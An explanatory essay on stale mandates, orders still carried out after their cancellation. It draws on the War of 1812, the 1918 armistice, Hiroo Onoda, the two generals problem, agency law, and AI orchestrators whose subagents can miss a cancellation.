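# Stale mandates: orders that are still carried out after they have been cancelled

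## What a stale mandate is

A stale mandate is an order that a subordinate keeps carrying out after the person or body that gave it has cancelled it or changed aims. Engineers similarly call a copy of data "stale" when it no longer matches the original. Long before computers, armies fought on after a war had ended because the news had not reached them. In law, the problem arises when an agent signs a contract for a client who has already withdrawn the agent's authority. In large computer systems, it arises when one machine keeps writing to a database after another has taken over its job. It now also arises in AI systems that work for hours or days on one assignment and hand parts of it to other AI systems.

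In an invented example, the director of a furniture company decides to bring out a line of oak tables. She asks her purchasing manager to obtain the timber and gives him a budget. He splits the job, asking one buyer to find a sawmill and sign a contract for the oak, and another to hire lorries. The director is the principal, meaning the person, body or system whose aims an order serves and who may cancel it. She has given the manager a mandate, which is a task and the authority to carry it out, in this case the authority to spend the company's money. The director, manager and buyers form a delegation chain, the sequence of superiors and subordinates through which a mandate passes, usually in smaller parts. The director is also the principal for the buyers' work, because it serves her aim even though the manager gives them their orders.

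On a Monday the director drops the tables, and that afternoon she writes to tell the manager. Her decision and the message together make up a cancellation. The manager is travelling and doesn't read the message until Wednesday. He then calls off the lorries but forgets the other buyer, who signs the timber contract on Friday. From Monday to Friday that buyer is working under a stale mandate, although he is doing what his superior asked. The staleness window is the time between the principal's decision to cancel and the last action under the old mandate, which is four days in this case. The director could also tell the bank to block the buyer's payments. That would be a revocation, the withdrawal of authority or access rights, and it would work even if nobody remembered to tell the buyer to stop.

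### The Battle of New Orleans

The director changed her mind and cancelled the order on the same afternoon. Governments often change their minds well before they cancel an order, and the best-known supposed case of a stale order depends on that delay.

On 24 December 1814, British and American envoys at Ghent signed a treaty to end the War of 1812. On 8 January 1815, Major-General Sir Edward Pakenham attacked the earthworks that Andrew Jackson's army had built outside New Orleans. *Instructions to Major-General Sir Edward Pakenham for the New Orleans Campaign* (The War of 1812 Magazine, 2011) puts his force at some 5,400 men, who had to cross 650 yards of open ground under fire. Nearly 300 British soldiers died, including Pakenham, and Associated Press (2015) put the wounded, captured and missing at almost six times that number. The ship carrying the treaty did not reach New York until 11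 February.

The war still had forty days to run when Pakenham attacked, so the battle was not a textbook stale mandate. Under Article 1 of the *Treaty of Peace and Amity*, hostilities would cease only once both parties had ratified the treaty, which meant formally binding themselves to what their envoys had signed. Britain ratified it on 31 December and the United States on 17 February 1815, and the two sides exchanged their ratified copies in Washington at eleven o'clock that night. The usual account, however, is that these men died after the war was over. The National Constitution Center, in *America’s “forgotten war” ended on this day, and few people knew* (2022), wrote that the treaty "officially ended" the war on 24 December and that the news came too late to prevent the slaughter.

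These dates come from the notes to *The Treaty of Ghent* in Hunter Miller's edition of American treaties. Other accounts differ slightly on when President James Madison signed. The National Park Service's *War's End* gives 16 February, which Miller records as the day of the Senate's consent, while Madison's *Proclamation* of 18 February gives the 17th. Nobody in Washington thought the war had ended at Christmas. Madison told the Senate in his *Special Message* of 15 February that the end of hostilities depended on when both parties ratified. Glenn Williams, a historian at the U.S. Army Center of Military History, corrected school textbooks on the same point in Army News Service's *Battle of New Orleans* (2015).

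The rule was deliberate. The day after the signing, the American envoys explained in a letter, reproduced in *The Treaty of Ghent*, that the British would accept a full ratification as the start of peace but would not risk a partial one. The British did not want to lay down their arms and then find that the Americans had altered the terms. So the British official who brought the treaty over had instructions to stop the fighting only if the United States ratified it without changes, as the National Park Service notes in *The Treaty of Ghent*.

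Pakenham's own orders followed the same logic. His authority came from the Prince Regent, who reigned in place of George III, through Earl Bathurst, the secretary of state for war and the colonies. On 24 October 1814, two months before the signing, Bathurst sent Pakenham a secret letter, which The War of 1812 Magazine prints in full. Bathurst told him that if he heard during the campaign that envoys had signed a peace, he was not to suspend hostilities until a person with the proper authority brought official word that the President had ratified it. In the meantime, he should take any chance of "signal success" without risking serious losses for a small advantage.

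Ronald Drez, a military historian who found the letter in the British archives, told the Associated Press that the orders amounted to an instruction to ignore a peace treaty and keep fighting. That goes beyond the text, in which Bathurst told Pakenham to disregard the signing of a treaty but also named the event that would end the campaign and described the messenger who would announce it.

So a faster ship to Louisiana with news of the signing would not have cancelled anything, since Pakenham already had orders for that case. The slow Atlantic crossing mattered because it delayed the decision to cancel, which is a different failure from a delay in delivering a cancellation. The treaty took 49 days to reach New York, but once it was in Washington, on 14 February, the President and the Senate dealt with it in three days. Had they received the text at Christmas and moved as quickly, both countries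 could have ratified before 8 January.

### Two senses of "stale"

Whether Pakenham's mandate was stale on 8 January depends on whether "stale" means that the principal's aim has changed or that the principal has cancelled the order.

On the first meaning, there is a fair case that the mandate was stale. By 31 December the British government had accepted terms that required each side to return the territory it had taken, including anything it took after the signing, except some disputed islands in Passamaquoddy Bay. Britain would therefore have had to return New Orleans if it had captured the city. But the attack still had some purpose. The National Park Service points out that Britain wanted to be in a strong position in case the Americans did not agree to the peace. Drez and other historians in the Associated Press report go further, holding that Britain regarded Napoleon's sale of Louisiana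 to the United States as illegal and meant to take the territory for itself. The wording of Article 1 counts against that theory, though it does not settle what ministers privately hoped for. A principal's aims are often harder to establish than the date of a ratification.

On the second meaning, Pakenham's mandate was in force on 8 January and still in force on 12 February, when the same army took Fort Bowyer at the entrance to Mobile Bay. It lapsed in principle when the treaty was ratified on 17 February, but the news still had to be sent out. Madison published a proclamation the next day requiring everyone in civil or military office to observe the treaty. In London, The Gazette published the Prince Regent's proclamation, which commanded all officers on sea and land to "forbear all acts of hostility" and was dated 17 March, four weeks after the ratification. The negotiators had expected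 such delays and had written into the treaty a timetable for ending captures at sea, with longer periods for more distant waters.

The two meanings put the fault in different places. If the aim has changed but nobody has cancelled the order, the subordinate still holds a valid mandate. Any failure lies with the principal, who may be slow or, like the British government, may have reasons to wait. If the principal has cancelled the order, the failure lies somewhere between the principal and the people doing the work. Bathurst's letter contains the argument against expecting a subordinate to notice a changed aim and stop unasked. He warned Pakenham not to endanger his force by acting as though ratification were certain, because the Americans might still refuse. A subordinate who guesses what the principal now wants can guess wrong, and an army that stands down on a rumour of peace may be unable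 to regain its position.

### Failures that resemble a stale mandate

Several other failures at New Orleans could easily be mistaken for stale mandates. Lieutenant-Colonel Thomas Mullins of the 44th Regiment had orders to bring up the ladders and brushwood bundles that the troops needed to cross the ditch in front of Jackson's line. In the dark he led his men past the redoubt where the equipment lay and halted at a battery further on, and the assault began before they could go back for it. Mullins's order was still in force, because Pakenham still wanted the ladders, but Mullins had misread or neglected it. Clearer orders or more careful officers can prevent that kind of failure.

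Pakenham also learned that morning that the force he had sent to seize the American guns across the river was running late. He attacked anyway. The delay weakened his plan, but it did not make his orders stale, because neither he nor his government had changed aims. A mandate becomes stale only when the people in charge change their aim, although other changes in the world can make it unwise.

Pakenham was then killed, but his orders stayed in effect for a while. Soldiers of the 93rd Highlanders stood in the open under fire because nobody had told them either to advance or to retreat. Major-General John Lambert, who commanded the reserve, took over and called off the attack. Computer engineers use the word "orphan" for a task that is still running after the process or superior that started it has stopped or gone. Lambert could end this orphaned attack because the chain of command above Pakenham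 was intact and command passed to him. When an issuer disappears without a successor, as when a company dissolves, there may be no one left with the right to change the aim or cancel the order.

Disobedience is harder to distinguish from a stale mandate by watching. A subordinate who has received a cancellation, believes it and carries on is disobeying. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant, held out in the Philippines until 1974 because he thought the news of peace was an enemy trick. His behaviour looked the same as disobedience, and the only difference was that he didn't believe the news. This matters in practice because better evidence might persuade someone who sincerely doubts a cancellation, but it wouldn't stop someone who already believes it.

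Goal drift is the reverse of a stale mandate, in which the principal changes what she wants and the subordinate keeps following the old order. An example of goal drift is a director who still wants her oak tables, but whose timber buyer has slowly come to care more about keeping a favourite sawmill in business than about price or quality. Reminding him of the original order will correct the drift, but the same reminder will send a buyer with a stale mandate further in the wrong direction.

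### Chains made of AI agents

Software can fill any place in a delegation chain. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It receives a goal and chooses a step, such as searching the web, running a program or sending an email. The result is added to the text it uses to choose the next step. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and hands parts of it to other agents, called subagents. In the furniture company, an orchestrator could replace the purchasing manager and two subagents could replace the buyers, while the director would still be the principal.

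A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The window holds the original instructions, later messages and tool results. Anything outside it has no effect on the next step unless a program puts it back in. Long assignments fill the window, and Docker, which offers a tool for running agents, warns in its documentation that a session stalls once a request no longer fits.

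The common remedy is compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the context with a summary. Docker's agents do this by default when they have used an estimated 90 per cent of the window. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a service in which the company's model, Claude, writes the summary itself. Shortening the context also helps because the quality of replies declines as a conversation grows. *Compaction*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute, includes cruder options that delete old tool results or trim the message history. Agents may also have a memory, a store of notes outside the window that they can consult later. Anthropic recommends it alongside compaction and subagents for long-running work.

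A summary leaves out some of the detail in the text it replaces. Anthropic advises developers to write their own instructions for the summary when the default summary drops something that a later turn needs. A sentence saying that the director has given up the tables could be such a detail.

### Where a cancellation can fail

A cancellation has to succeed at five stages before the old mandate is finished, whether people or programs make up the chain:

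1. Someone or something must carry the message to the subordinate. The furniture director's message waited two days for the manager to read it.
2. The subordinate must recognise it as genuine and as meant for him. Bathurst prepared for this stage when he told Pakenham to expect a person with proper authority.
3. Everyone who has delegated part of the task must pass the cancellation on. The manager remembered the lorries and forgot the timber, and an orchestrator can likewise stop its own work while a subagent continues.
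4. Work already under way must stop, and this can be difficult even for a willing subordinate. A column of infantry halfway across a field needs somewhere to go, and a signed contract still binds the company.
5. The new goal must replace the old one in memory. If the old goal survives in a written plan, a scheduled job or the summary of an earlier conversation, someone may take it up again after all work has stopped.

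A failure at any one stage is enough to leave a mandate stale. If each of the five stages had a 95 per cent chance of success (an invented figure), independent of the others, the chance of getting through all five would be 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent, so nearly one cancellation in four would fail. If the cancellation had to reach ten subordinates, each through five separate stages, the chance that all ten would stop would be about 8 per cent. Real stages are rarely independent. One proclamation can inform a whole army, which improves the odds, but a manager who forgets to pass on a cancellation can leave every buyer below him still buying.

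## How a cancellation travels, and how long it takes

A cancellation goes down a delegation chain in hops, each from one superior to one subordinate. At every hop it waits for someone to send it, spends time on the way and then waits for someone to read it. The staleness window for a worker at the end of the chain is the sum of these delays plus the time he needs to stop:

W = t₁ + t₂ + … + t_d + s

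Here d is the number of hops, t₁ is the delay at the first hop, t₂ the delay at the second and so on, and s is the time to stop. In an invented case with four hops, a day's delay at each and two days for the last worker to wind up his job, the window is six days. Faster transport shortens only part of the window, because an email that arrives in seconds can still sit unread for two days, as the furniture director's message did.

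An organisation's window is as long as that of its slowest member. Suppose a company has 625 workers, each with a 1 in 100 chance of being on leave when the news arrives (again invented figures). If the absences are independent, the chance that nobody is away is 0.99⁶²⁵, or roughly 1 in 500. Somebody will almost certainly hear late, even if most people hear within the hour.

The sum also assumes the message arrives. If it gets lost, the worker carries on until he finishes the job, runs out of money or hears about the cancellation some other way.

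### Losses along the chain

If each superior passes the cancellation on with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it reaches a worker d hops down is p^d. If each superior passes it on 98 times in 100, it reaches a given worker four hops down only about 92 times in 100.

Lost messages matter more when the chain branches. If a principal has five subordinates, each of whom has five more, and so on for four hops, the levels contain 5, 25, 125 and 625 people. If each message gets through with probability p = 0.98 (these numbers are invented too), an average of 625 × (1 − 0.98⁴), or about 49, workers at the bottom will never hear of the cancellation. Everyone hears only if all 780 messages get through, which has a chance of about 1 in 7 million.

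If the sender at every hop sends two independent messages, a hop fails only when both messages fail, which happens 4 times in 10,000. The expected number of missed workers then falls to about one, and the chance of reaching everyone rises to about 73 per cent.

The average of one missed worker is misleading, because a single failure at the first hop cuts off 125 workers at once. With single messages, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. Doubling the messages reduces the chance to about 1 in 500, but these failures still account for a quarter of the expected loss. The easiest precaution is therefore to make five telephone calls at the top of the chain, which protect all 625 workers against the worst case.

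A second message helps only if it can get through when the first one doesn't. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, American commanders sent several orders to move the USS Liberty, an intelligence ship, further from the coast of Sinai. American official inquiries later found that the military communications system had misrouted some of the orders, one as far as the Philippines, and delayed others. None had reached the ship by 8 June, when Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked it while it was still on its original station. Repeating the order did little good because the copies depended on the same overloaded system. Even prompt delivery might not have saved the ship, since it also needed time to sail clear.

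A principal can sometimes avoid the chain by broadcasting to everyone directly. That cuts four hops to one, so at p = 0.98 the expected number of workers who miss the cancellation falls from about 48 to 12 or 13. But a single broken transmitter can then keep the message from reaching anyone.

### Article 2 of the Treaty of Ghent

The diplomats who ended the War of 1812 had no way to broadcast the peace, and many of the people they had to reach were at sea. Article 2 of the *Treaty of Peace and Amity* required both governments, immediately after ratification, to send their armies, squadrons, officers and citizens orders to stop fighting. Because captains would go on capturing ships until those orders arrived, the article also set a time limit for each region, and both sides had to return any vessel or goods taken there after that limit. The dates in the last column are counted from the ratification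 of 17 February 1815.

| Where the capture took place | Days allowed | Limit reached |
|---|---|---|
| The coast of North America between 23° and 50° north, and the Atlantic as far east as 36° west | 12 | 1 March |
| The rest of the Atlantic north of the equator, the British and Irish channels, the Gulf of Mexico and the West Indies | 30 | 19 March |
| The North Seas, the Baltic and the Mediterranean | 40 | 29 March |
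| The Atlantic south of the equator, as far as the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 | 18 April |
| Everywhere else south of the equator | 90 | 18 May |
| All other parts of the world | 120 | 17 June |

The shortest limit, twelve days, was realistic for ships near the shore. British captains off Georgia received official word of the peace on 25 February, eight days after ratification, according to Theodore Roosevelt's *The Naval War of 1812* (1882, chapter IX). But a ship at 36° west, well over halfway to Europe, would have needed luck to meet anyone with the news in that time.

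Under these limits, a court needed only the date and position of a capture to decide who owned the ship. It didn't have to establish whether the captain had heard of the peace or was lying about it. The rule settled who bore the losses from slow news, but it did not speed up the news. On 23 March, for example, 34 days after the war ended, the American sloop Hornet fought the British brig Penguin off Tristan da Cunha, in the South Atlantic. The Penguin lost 14 men killed and 28 wounded, and the Americans destroyed her because she was too badly damaged to keep. The limit for those waters had not expired, so Article 2 gave the British no claim to the ship. The article offered nothing for deaths, even after a limit had expired.

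### The Peacock and the Nautilus

The Hornet had left New York on 23 January with another sloop, the Peacock, under Master Commandant Lewis Warrington, to join the frigate President and raid British trade in the Indian Ocean. They sailed nineteen days before the treaty reached New York, and they didn't know that a British squadron had already captured the President with their commodore, Stephen Decatur, aboard. After a British warship chased the Hornet so hard that her crew threw nearly all her guns overboard, the Peacock went on alone. She had no fixed address and no superior within reach, so anyone who wanted to cancel her orders had to find her first.

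On 30 June the Peacock met the Nautilus, an East India Company brig, off the coast of Java. The brig's captain, Lieutenant Charles Boyce, had just received official confirmation of the peace (USS Constitution Museum, 2015). The Peacock was flying British colours, so he saw no danger and sent a boat across with the news. The Americans took the boat's crew prisoner.

Warrington maintained that the purser in the boat, a Mr Bartlett, did not mention peace, but Bartlett swore that he did. Boyce then called across the water to ask whether Warrington knew that the war was over. Warrington took this for a trick to let the brig escape under the guns of a nearby fort, and he ordered Boyce to lower his flag. Boyce refused, and the Peacock opened fire. The Nautilus had 14 guns against the Peacock's 22, and surrendered after one broadside or two, depending on the witness. Boyce lost a leg, and Roosevelt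 counts seven people on the Nautilus killed or mortally wounded and eight others wounded.

The staleness window was 133 days. The strait where the ships fought lies south of the equator, so the applicable limit had expired on 18 May, 43 days before the fight. Even the 120-day limit for the remotest seas had expired on 17 June. Warrington gave the brig back the next day. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Peacock (Sloop-of-War) i* records that a court of inquiry in Boston cleared him of all blame. But Roosevelt thought it almost impossible that Bartlett had kept silent, and pointed out that Warrington could have held so weak an opponent at close range while he checked the story. On that reading, the long voyage doesn't excuse the broadside, although it explains why Warrington heard nothing until the end of June.

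Fast delivery would not have prevented every such clash. Captain Bartholomew of the Erebus, one of the British captains off Georgia, fired on an American gunboat about three weeks after those captains had received their official notice. The gunboat was carrying dispatches to Bartholomew's admiral. He apologised and let it go.

### The morning of 11 November 1918

By the end of the First World War, radio had cut the delay from months to minutes. German and Allied delegates signed the armistice shortly after 5 a.m. on 11 November 1918, and it took effect at 11 a.m. A transmitter on the Eiffel Tower broadcast the news at 5.40, and it reached London before six, according to the history blog Behind Their Lines (2017). The fighting still continued. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 023* counts more than 3,000 killed and 8,000 wounded between the signing and the cease-fire. Behind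 Their Lines gives at least 2,738 dead and nearly 11,000 casualties for the whole day, so the exact toll is uncertain, though the totals are close.

Most of the evidence suggests that slow messengers were not to blame for these deaths. According to RealClearHistory's *Wasted American Lives on Armistice Day* (2016), American forces alone suffered more than 3,500 casualties that day, although people had known unofficially for two days that the end was coming and had known the exact hour since five that morning. At two and a half minutes to eleven, an American naval gun crew fired a shell at a target more than 20 miles away, timed to land seconds before the cease-fire. Private Henry Gunther, usually counted as the last soldier to fall, died at 10.59 while charging a German checkpoint.

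The orders to attack were still valid because the armistice allowed both sides to fight until eleven. Commanders were also free to stop sooner, but some chose not to. The North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources (2018) blames commanders who wanted one last fight, while We Are The Mighty, a military news and history site, says Allied leaders weren't sure the Germans would keep their word. Both explanations could be true of different men. In November 1919 General John Pershing, who had commanded the American forces, was questioned about the conduct of the war by a House committee. He still believed that the Germans had got off lightly. A faster telegraph would have changed little, since the people who could have saved those lives already had the news and needed a reason to act on it before the deadline.

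The same armistice did produce a stale mandate in Africa. General Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck was leading a German force through Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, far from any German-controlled telegraph line. He learned of the armistice days late, from the British, and laid down his arms in the second half of November. His window was much shorter than Warrington's. But unlike the commanders in France, who had almost six hours to think about their order, he could do nothing about his until it reached him.

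### The coordinated attack problem

A timber buyer can stop work as soon as he hears of the cancellation, whatever the other buyers do. If two battalions are side by side, each may have to wait, because withdrawing alone would leave the other exposed. Each needs to know that the other has received the message, and ensuring this is much harder than delivering the message.

Computer scientists study the difficulty through a story about two generals. Their divisions are camped on separate hills above an enemy in the valley. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose, so neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They have not agreed on a plan in advance and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

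General A sends General B word to attack at dawn, and the messenger gets through. A doesn't know that, so he won't attack yet. B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement, which also arrives. But B doesn't know that it arrived, and he knows that A won't attack without it. So A must acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) sets out the proof that no number of messages is enough. Suppose that some plan guarantees that the generals attack together after a certain number of deliveries. Whoever sends the last message must attack without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it doesn't. The plan would therefore work without that message. Repeating the argument removes every message, but B can't know about the attack without one, so no such plan exists.

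Halpern and Moses explain what is missing by distinguishing levels of knowledge. Write Eφ for "everyone in the group knows the fact φ". Then E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and E³φ adds another layer. Common knowledge, written Cφ, requires all the layers at once:

Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ, and so on without end

When a cancellation is announced to everyone together, each person also learns that the others have heard it. If it is instead passed down a chain in private messages, everyone may end up knowing that the work is off without knowing who else knows.

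Two results settle the generals' case. First, if a plan never lets one general attack alone, the attack must be common knowledge when it happens. A general acts only on what he has seen, so whenever he attacks under such a plan, the other general is attacking too in every situation that looks the same to him. He therefore knows that both are attacking. The same holds for the other general, and the reasoning repeats for every further layer of knowledge. Second, where any message might fail to arrive, messages cannot create common knowledge of anything that would not have been common knowledge without them, because each delivery adds at most one layer and common knowledge requires infinitely many.

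Halpern and Moses also show that even when the generals needn't attack at the same time, no plan can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will. A plan can make this very likely, given suitable odds of delivery, and most organisations will settle for that. Often they need even less. A director who wants to know whether her buyer has heard needs only one acknowledgement, even if the buyer is unsure that she received it. The impossibility proof matters only where one party would do serious harm by stopping without the other.

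### Why a fixed hour helps

Common knowledge can be out of reach even when every message arrives. In another example from Halpern and Moses, a message takes either no time or exactly ε seconds, and both parties know this. Suppose ε is 60 and the sender writes "stop" at noon without putting the time on the message. By 12.01 he can be sure that the receiver has it, but she can't tell how long it took. If it reaches her at 12.01, it could have left just then, so she can't be sure until 12.02 that the sender knows she has it. The sender can't rule out that it arrived at 12.01, so he also has to wait until 12.02 to know that she knows that he knows she has it. Each further level of knowing what the other knows takes another minute, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so they never reach it.

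If both have the same clock, the sender can solve this by adding "sent at noon" to the message. Both then know that it will have arrived by 12.01, so at 12.01 its arrival becomes common knowledge without any acknowledgement. Uncertainty about the delay had prevented this before. Even a slow message would create common knowledge if everyone knew exactly how long it took.

An order to cease fire at a fixed future hour works the same way. If everyone is certain to have the order before eleven, each soldier can stop at eleven knowing that the others are stopping too. That is a good reason for the six-hour gap in 1918, regardless of how commanders used it.

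Setting a fixed hour solves only part of the problem, because it doesn't help a unit that never receives the order. According to History Learning Site, a popular history website, a German named Tomas walked towards some Americans after eleven that day and was shot, because a breakdown in communications meant the Americans didn't know the war was over. A later hour gives the message more time to reach everyone, but the old mandate stays in force until then, and people can go on dying under it.

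Clocks never agree perfectly either. Halpern and Moses prove that even the smallest imprecision of this kind prevents any new fact from becoming common knowledge in the strict sense. Even the father's announcement doesn't become common knowledge in that sense, because his children don't all take it in at the same instant. Halpern and Moses therefore define a weaker state in which everyone comes to know the fact within an interval of ε, and knows that the others will too. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) offers another definition, which works in changing situations where the traditional kind of common knowledge never arises. The weaker state is usually enough for a cease-fire. Troops whose watches differ by a minute will stop within about a minute of each other, so the danger lasts only about that long.

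The principal does not need to send a cancellation if they set an end time in the original mandate. A lease, for example, lapses at a set time unless someone renews it.

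## Whether the subordinate has been told, and believes it

In December 1944, the Japanese army sent Second Lieutenant Hiroo Onoda, an intelligence officer trained in guerrilla warfare, to the Philippine island of Lubang. His orders had no end date. He was to wreck the island's airstrip and pier before the Americans landed, and to destroy any enemy planes or boats that tried to land. His superiors forbade him to surrender or kill himself under any circumstances. By his own later account, a general promised that the army would come back for him, even if it took years.

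Onoda received word of Japan's surrender in October 1945, and people kept sending it to him for decades. He rejected it and kept fighting until March 1974, so delivering the message faster would have made no difference.

### Twenty-eight years on Lubang

Officers on Lubang who outranked Onoda stopped him from carrying out his original mission. The Americans landed on 28 February 1945, and most of the other Japanese soon died or surrendered. Onoda led Corporal Shimada and two privates, Kozuka and Akatsu, into the mountains.

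In October another band of holdouts showed the four men a note, left by islanders, saying that the war had ended on 15 August and that they should come down. The men took it for Allied propaganda, reasoning that nobody would have shot at them if the war were over. Towards the end of the year, aircraft dropped leaflets carrying a surrender order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose Fourteenth Area Army included Onoda's unit. The men studied the leaflets and decided that they were fakes. Yamashita far outranked the major who finally persuaded Onoda, but a printed order in Yamashita's name was easy to forge.

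Akatsu left the group in 1949 and surrendered six months later. The others regarded this as a betrayal and became more cautious. When aircraft dropped letters and photographs from their families in 1952, they suspected another trick.

Philippine soldiers killed Shimada in 1954. Police killed Kozuka in October 1972, during a raid in which he and Onoda were burning villagers' harvested rice to show other Japanese forces that they were still on duty. Local people and police shot at the men because of the raids they carried out under their old orders, and the shooting made it look as if the war was still going on.

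In February 1974 a young Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, went looking for Onoda and found him after four days. They became friends, but Onoda said he would stop only on orders from his commanding officer, Major Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had given him his last instructions. Suzuki took photographs home as proof, and the government traced Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller. On 9 March Taniguchi met Onoda in the jungle, told him that the Fourteenth Area Army had ceased all combat, and formally relieved his squadron of its duties. Onoda surrendered the next day. That army had disappeared decades earlier, so the order had no real authority, but Onoda knew the man who gave it.

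That is Onoda's version, and some people dispute it. Beatrice Trefalt, a scholar of Japan at Monash University, points out that he had newspapers and a transistor radio. The ghostwriter of his memoir, Tsuda Shin, later wrote that Onoda knew the war was over and chose to continue. If Tsuda was right, Onoda was being disobedient, and Taniguchi's visit only gave him an honourable way to stop. His surrender a day after the order fits either account. For the islanders, who alleged that he and his men had killed up to 30 civilians, what Onoda knew determines whether any such killings were a soldier's terrible mistake or murder.

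### How much a message should change a belief

If Onoda was sincere, he may have been less irrational than he looks. Bayes's rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move someone's belief. Write W for "the war is over" and E for the evidence:

P(W | E) = P(E | W) × P(W) / [P(E | W) × P(W) + P(E | not W) × P(not W)]

P(W) is the prior, the probability the soldier gives to the war being over before he sees the evidence. P(E | W) is the chance of seeing that evidence if the war is over, and P(E | not W) is the chance of seeing it if the war is still on. The result, P(W | E), is the probability he should give to the war being over after he sees the evidence.

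Suppose, with invented numbers, that a soldier starts with a prior of 0.05. If the war is over, he will probably find a leaflet saying so, with a chance of 0.9. But an enemy who wants him to surrender might drop the same leaflet during the war, and he puts the chance of that at 0.5. After reading it, he should believe in peace with probability

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.09

Now suppose that his own commander walks into the camp and orders him to stop. The chance of this is again 0.9 in peacetime but only 0.001 during the war, because the enemy would have to capture the commander and turn him, or find a convincing double. Replacing 0.5 with 0.001 gives a probability of about 0.98 that the war is over. The leaflet and the order have the same content and are equally likely in peacetime, so the difference comes entirely from how hard each would be to fake.

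Many leaflets from the same source are less persuasive than one commander because they are not independent evidence. One leaflet multiplies the odds of peace by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, so ten independent ones would multiply them by about 357 and raise the soldier's belief that the war is over to 95 per cent. But an enemy who has printed one false leaflet will probably print more, so once the first has arrived, a second is likely whether the war is over or not. If each further leaflet has a chance of 0.95 in peace and 0.9 in war, ten more will raise his belief only from 9 to about 14 per cent. A letter from his family adds more than another leaflet, but not much more if he suspects that the same people are behind both.

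Onoda's scepticism about the leaflets is easier to defend than his reading of the gunfire. Police will shoot at men who burn rice whether or not there is a war, so by Bayes's rule the shots should hardly have changed his belief about whether the war was over.

What the soldier should do also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let a be the harm from stopping while the order still stands, and b the harm from carrying on after it has ended. Stopping does less harm on average when P(W | E) is greater than a/(a + b). If a wrongful surrender is ten times as bad as a needless raid, the soldier should hold out until he is about 91 per cent sure the order has ended. If he gives the villagers' lives their proper weight, b rises and the threshold falls. He could also lie low for a week while someone checks the story. That might do only a fifteenth as much harm as carrying on wrongly, which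 would lower the threshold to about 6 per cent, so a single leaflet would be reason enough to lie low.

### Sakae Oba and the Shenandoah

Captain Sakae Oba led a group of soldiers and civilians into the jungle after the Americans won the battle of Saipan in 1944. Like Onoda, he would not take the enemy's word that the war was over and wanted an order from his own side. In late November 1945 a Japanese general who had commanded a brigade on the island went into the hills with surrender orders from the Japanese high command. Oba brought his men out on 1 December, three months after the formal surrender. Onoda might have come out just as early if someone had sent Taniguchi in 1945, but that is only a guess, given the doubts about what he really believed.

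James Waddell, who commanded the Confederate raider CSS Shenandoah, had no superior within reach to ask. In late June 1865, while hunting American whaling ships in the far north Pacific, he captured a vessel whose captain had a San Francisco newspaper. It reported that General Robert E. Lee had surrendered and that the Confederate government had fled from Richmond. It also printed a proclamation by the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, that the war would go on, but Davis had issued this on 4 April, five days before Lee's surrender, so it did not show whether he still intended to fight after the surrender. Waddell carried on and soon captured about ten more whalers.

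In early August Waddell met a British merchant ship from San Francisco. Her captain told him that the other Confederate armies had surrendered and that Davis was a prisoner. The captain had little reason to invent this, unlike an American prisoner, who might lie to save his ship. Waddell put his guns below deck and sailed to Liverpool, where he surrendered to the British authorities on 6 November.

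Waddell never received an order to stop from his own government, which by then no longer existed. If he had insisted on one, as Onoda did, he could have gone on burning whalers indefinitely. A rule of obeying only one's own commander protects against enemy tricks, but it needs an exception for when that commander can no longer give orders.

### The Japanese cease-fire of August 1945

Emperor Hirohito announced the surrender on the radio on 15 August 1945, when Japan still had millions of soldiers overseas. His high command ordered a cease-fire the next day. In a message to General Douglas MacArthur, the Allied commander, the Japanese estimated how long the order would take to have full effect:

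| Theatre | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Japan | 48 hours |
| China, Manchuria, Korea and most of the southern regions | 6 days |
| Bougainville | 8 days |
| New Guinea and the Philippines | 12 days |

They added that they could not predict whether or when the order would reach the front line in New Guinea and in the Philippines, where Onoda was.

The Japanese also expected that some troops would not believe an order to surrender. The army in China had about a million men and did not think it had lost. Days before the Emperor announced the surrender, a colonel at the war ministry had drafted an instruction for broadcast that urged the troops to keep fighting. On the night before the announcement, rebel officers in Tokyo killed General Takeshi Mori, who commanded the Imperial Guards, and stamped a false order with his real seal. The order told his troops to occupy the palace, and they obeyed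 it for some hours.

The Emperor sent members of his own family to confirm the surrender. Prince Takeda flew to the headquarters in Manchuria, Prince Asaka to China and Prince Kan'in to the southern command, and the Japanese government asked the Allies to let the princes' planes through. A general who might have dismissed a telegram as an American trick could hardly do the same with a prince. The visits also made it harder for commanders who believed the news to pretend that they didn't.

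But there were only three princes, and they went to headquarters. The order still had to pass through ordinary channels to men who had often lost contact with their units. Some of those who stayed in the jungle had never heard of the surrender. Others feared that the Allies would execute them or felt that honour forbade surrender, and either reason could have kept them there even if they believed the news.

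### Who pays when the agent has not heard

Courts have had to decide who bears the loss when someone acts on authority that has already been withdrawn. Roman law dealt with this under *mandatum*, a contract by which one person took on a task for another without pay. The jurist Paul considers such a case in the *Digest*, the collection that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. I tell you to buy a farm, then write to tell you not to, and you buy it before you learn of my letter. Paul concludes that I must still reimburse you, because someone who takes on a mandate should not lose by it.

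Justinian's *Institutes*, a textbook of the same year, extends this to the principal's death. The death ends the mandate, but an agent who carries it out without knowing of it can still recover his costs. The rule also covers outsiders. If a man frees the slave who manages his money, and debtors who haven't heard about it keep paying the former steward, their debts are settled.

Modern American law similarly distinguishes between the agent and the outsider. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law published by the American Law Institute in 2006, separates actual from apparent authority. An agent has actual authority when he reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants him to act. Revocation of that authority takes effect when the agent has notice of it. Apparent authority depends on what the outsider reasonably believes, and it can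 outlast actual authority.

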